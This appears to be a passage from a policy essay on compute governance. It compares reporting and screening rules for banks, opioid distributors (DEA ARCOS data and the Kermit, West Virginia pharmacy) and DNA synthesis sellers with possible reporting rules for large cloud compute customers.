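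The Treasury exempted American companies from reporting their beneficial owners in March 2025. It made the exemption permanent in August 2026 and announced that it would delete the information US persons had already submitted (U.S. Treasury's *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* (2026)). Foreign companies registered to do business in the United States must still report their foreign owners. Banks must still identify the owners of their business customers, as Sanneh (2026) explains in *Fincen moves to rewrite banks' due diligence requirements*.

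The Treasury's reason for the exemption was the burden on millions of law-abiding small businesses. That is a fair objection to such a broad register, but the exemption also covers American companies with foreign parents. A Chinese developer could set up a company in Delaware and rent chips through it, and the cloud provider would have no federal register to check.

A register's accuracy also depends on how well its entries are checked. Britain opened a public register of company owners in 2016 but let companies enter almost anything. Two years later the campaign group Global Witness found about 4,000 listed owners under the age of two. Britain began requiring identity checks in November 2025.

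### What the government knew about opioid shipments

US drug companies give the government much more precise information than banks do. Under a 1970 law, manufacturers and distributors report their shipments of strong opioids, such as oxycodone, to the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA). Its database, ARCOS, records the seller, the buyer, the drug, the quantity and the date. The DEA could therefore add up what a pharmacy had bought from all its suppliers, while each distributor knew only its own sales.

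Distributors also had to look for suspicious orders and report them to the DEA. A 1971 regulation describes these as orders of unusual size or frequency, or orders that depart substantially from a normal pattern.

From 2006 to 2012 companies shipped 76 billion oxycodone and hydrocodone pills across the country. Six companies, three of them retail chains supplying their own pharmacies, handled about three-quarters. In 2016 Eric Eyre of the Charleston Gazette-Mail reported that distributors had sent almost nine million hydrocodone pills in two years to one pharmacy in Kermit, West Virginia, a town of about 400 people. Even if the pharmacy had served all 27,000 residents of the surrounding county, that would have been

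9,000,000 ÷ 2 ÷ 27,000 ≈ 170 pills

per person per year.

Drug distributors reported far too few suspicious orders. In Colorado, McKesson processed more than 1.6 million orders for controlled drugs between 2008 and 2013 and reported 16 as suspicious. It had paid $13.25 million in 2008 to settle similar allegations, a trivial amount for one of the country's largest companies, and paid another $150 million in 2017. Banks, by contrast, reported too much, probably because they faced larger penalties and closer supervision.

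But the DEA already had the sales figures and could have investigated the Kermit pharmacy without a distributor reporting it. A House committee reported in 2018 that the agency had made little use of ARCOS to look for problems. Many companies reported only once a quarter, so the data could be months old. In 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general found that the DEA's central database of suspicious orders had reports from only eight of about 1,400 manufacturers and distributors. Most of the others sent theirs to local offices, which generally didn't pass them on.

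The DEA also had considerable power to act. It could immediately suspend a distributor's registration, although a 2016 law made this harder. It also set national production limits, and let the limit for oxycodone more than quadruple between 2002 and 2013.

The public saw the detailed figures only because thousands of towns, counties and other plaintiffs sued the drug companies. A federal judge in Ohio ordered the DEA to give its data to the plaintiffs' lawyers but kept it secret from the public. The Washington Post and the Gazette-Mail's owner challenged the secrecy and won on appeal, and the court released the first records in July 2019. In 2022 the three largest distributors finalised a settlement of up to $21 billion without admitting wrongdoing. They maintain that they supplied licensed pharmacies that were filling doctors' prescriptions. The records helped to assign responsibility, but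 they came out too late to prevent the oversupply of pills, and by then illegal fentanyl was causing most opioid deaths.

In 2010 and 2011, state and federal officials closed many Florida clinics that sold opioid prescriptions to almost anyone. Alene Kennedy-Hendricks and colleagues, using North Carolina for comparison, estimated in 2016 that the crackdown prevented about 1,000 deaths in 34 months. The crackdown combined raids with new state laws, so the study can't show how much the sales data contributed. Still, the result supports the view that collecting data from suppliers achieves little unless an authority acts on it. The DEA's failure suggests that legal powers aren't enough either, because somebody has to analyse the data in time to act.

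Since 2018 the US Drug Enforcement Administration has let drug distributors see how many other companies supply a pharmacy, and a law passed that year gave them access to the quantities supplied as well. Cloud providers would need similar help to notice a customer that divides its work among them.

### Checking orders for DNA

A company that makes DNA can check the order as well as the customer. A biologist sends it a genetic sequence, and the company makes the molecule and posts it. Before filling the order, a careful seller uses software to compare the sequence with those of dangerous viruses, bacteria and toxins. If the software finds a match, an employee asks where the customer works and why they need the DNA, since some customers, such as vaccine laboratories, may have a good reason.

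Many large sellers have agreed to these checks through the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, founded in 2009. Its members are often said to hold about 80 percent of the market, but that estimate is old and hard to verify. Sellers outside the consortium can skip the checks and charge less.

Tests of these checks have had worrying results. In 2006 a Guardian journalist had a short, modified piece of smallpox DNA delivered to a home address. Rey Edison, Shay Toner and Kevin Esvelt of MIT ran a much larger test in 2023 with the FBI's approval. They ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 sellers, and 36 sent them. The fragments were legal to sell, and turning them into a virus would take considerable skill, but each seller saw only its own order and not what the others were being asked to supply.

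AI has made harmful orders easier to disguise. Bruce Wittmann, Eric Horvitz and colleagues at Microsoft and elsewhere reported in 2025 that they used AI to redesign 72 dangerous proteins so that the DNA coding for them looked unfamiliar. Screening programs missed many of the new versions. After an update, the programs caught about 97 percent of the versions most likely to work. The researchers worked only on computers, without making the proteins.

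US rules have been unstable. Under a 2024 policy based on Joe Biden's AI order, researchers with federal funding were to buy DNA only from sellers that screened their orders. In May 2025 Donald Trump told officials to revise or replace the policy within 90 days, but they missed the deadline. In early 2026 Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced a bill to make screening compulsory. The European Commission proposed compulsory checks of orders and customers in its Biotech Act in December 2025. Neither proposal was law in early 2026.

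### How does cloud compute compare?

| | Banks | Opioid distributors | DNA sellers | Cloud compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of suppliers | 14,554 US institutions | About 1,400, including manufacturers | At least 38 | More than 100, but three have 63% of the market |
| Ease of switching | Easy for most customers | Fairly easy for a pharmacy | Easy, even across borders | Easy for small jobs, hard for the largest |
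| What looks suspicious | Often unclear | Far more pills than local people could need | Clear for known threats, unclear for disguised ones | Amount is clear, purpose is not |
| Cost of a missed case | Usually limited, occasionally a terrorist attack | Many deaths over several years | Possibly a pandemic | Usually small, possibly catastrophic |

A reporting rule for cloud compute could give officials far fewer reports to read than banking rules do. Banks file about 13,000 suspicious activity reports a day. At most 2,000 customers worldwide could use 10^26 operations in a year, so a rule requiring a report on each of them would produce fewer than six reports a day, and officials could read them all. This advantage would disappear if the rule covered every small account, or if providers had to report anything that seemed odd.

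Large AI developers would also find it harder to switch suppliers than money launderers do. Judge and Kashyap note that launderers tend to use whichever part of the financial system has the weakest controls, which may be a casino or a cryptocurrency exchange instead of a bank. A developer that needs 30,000 connected chips has fewer choices, though it could look abroad or divide the work. Banks have legal protection when they share suspicions with one another, and more than 7,200 financial institutions have registered to do so. But only about 65,000 of the 4.8 million suspicious activity reports in 2025 mentioned such sharing, so legal protection alone may not persuade competing cloud providers to cooperate.

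Suppliers can count chip-hours, just as they can count pills. But while officials know roughly how many painkillers a county needs, a large order for compute is normal for a successful AI company. Having providers report all very large customers would therefore make more sense than asking them which ones seem suspicious. The regulator could then compare the reports with what developers had disclosed.

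DNA screening is the closest parallel because of the harm a missed case could do. No publicly known attack has used DNA bought from these companies, but this doesn't show that the checks work, because such attacks would be rare even without them. A compute regulator would find it just as hard to prove that its rules had prevented anything. It could test providers as the MIT researchers did, by sending them fake customers and counting how many they accept.
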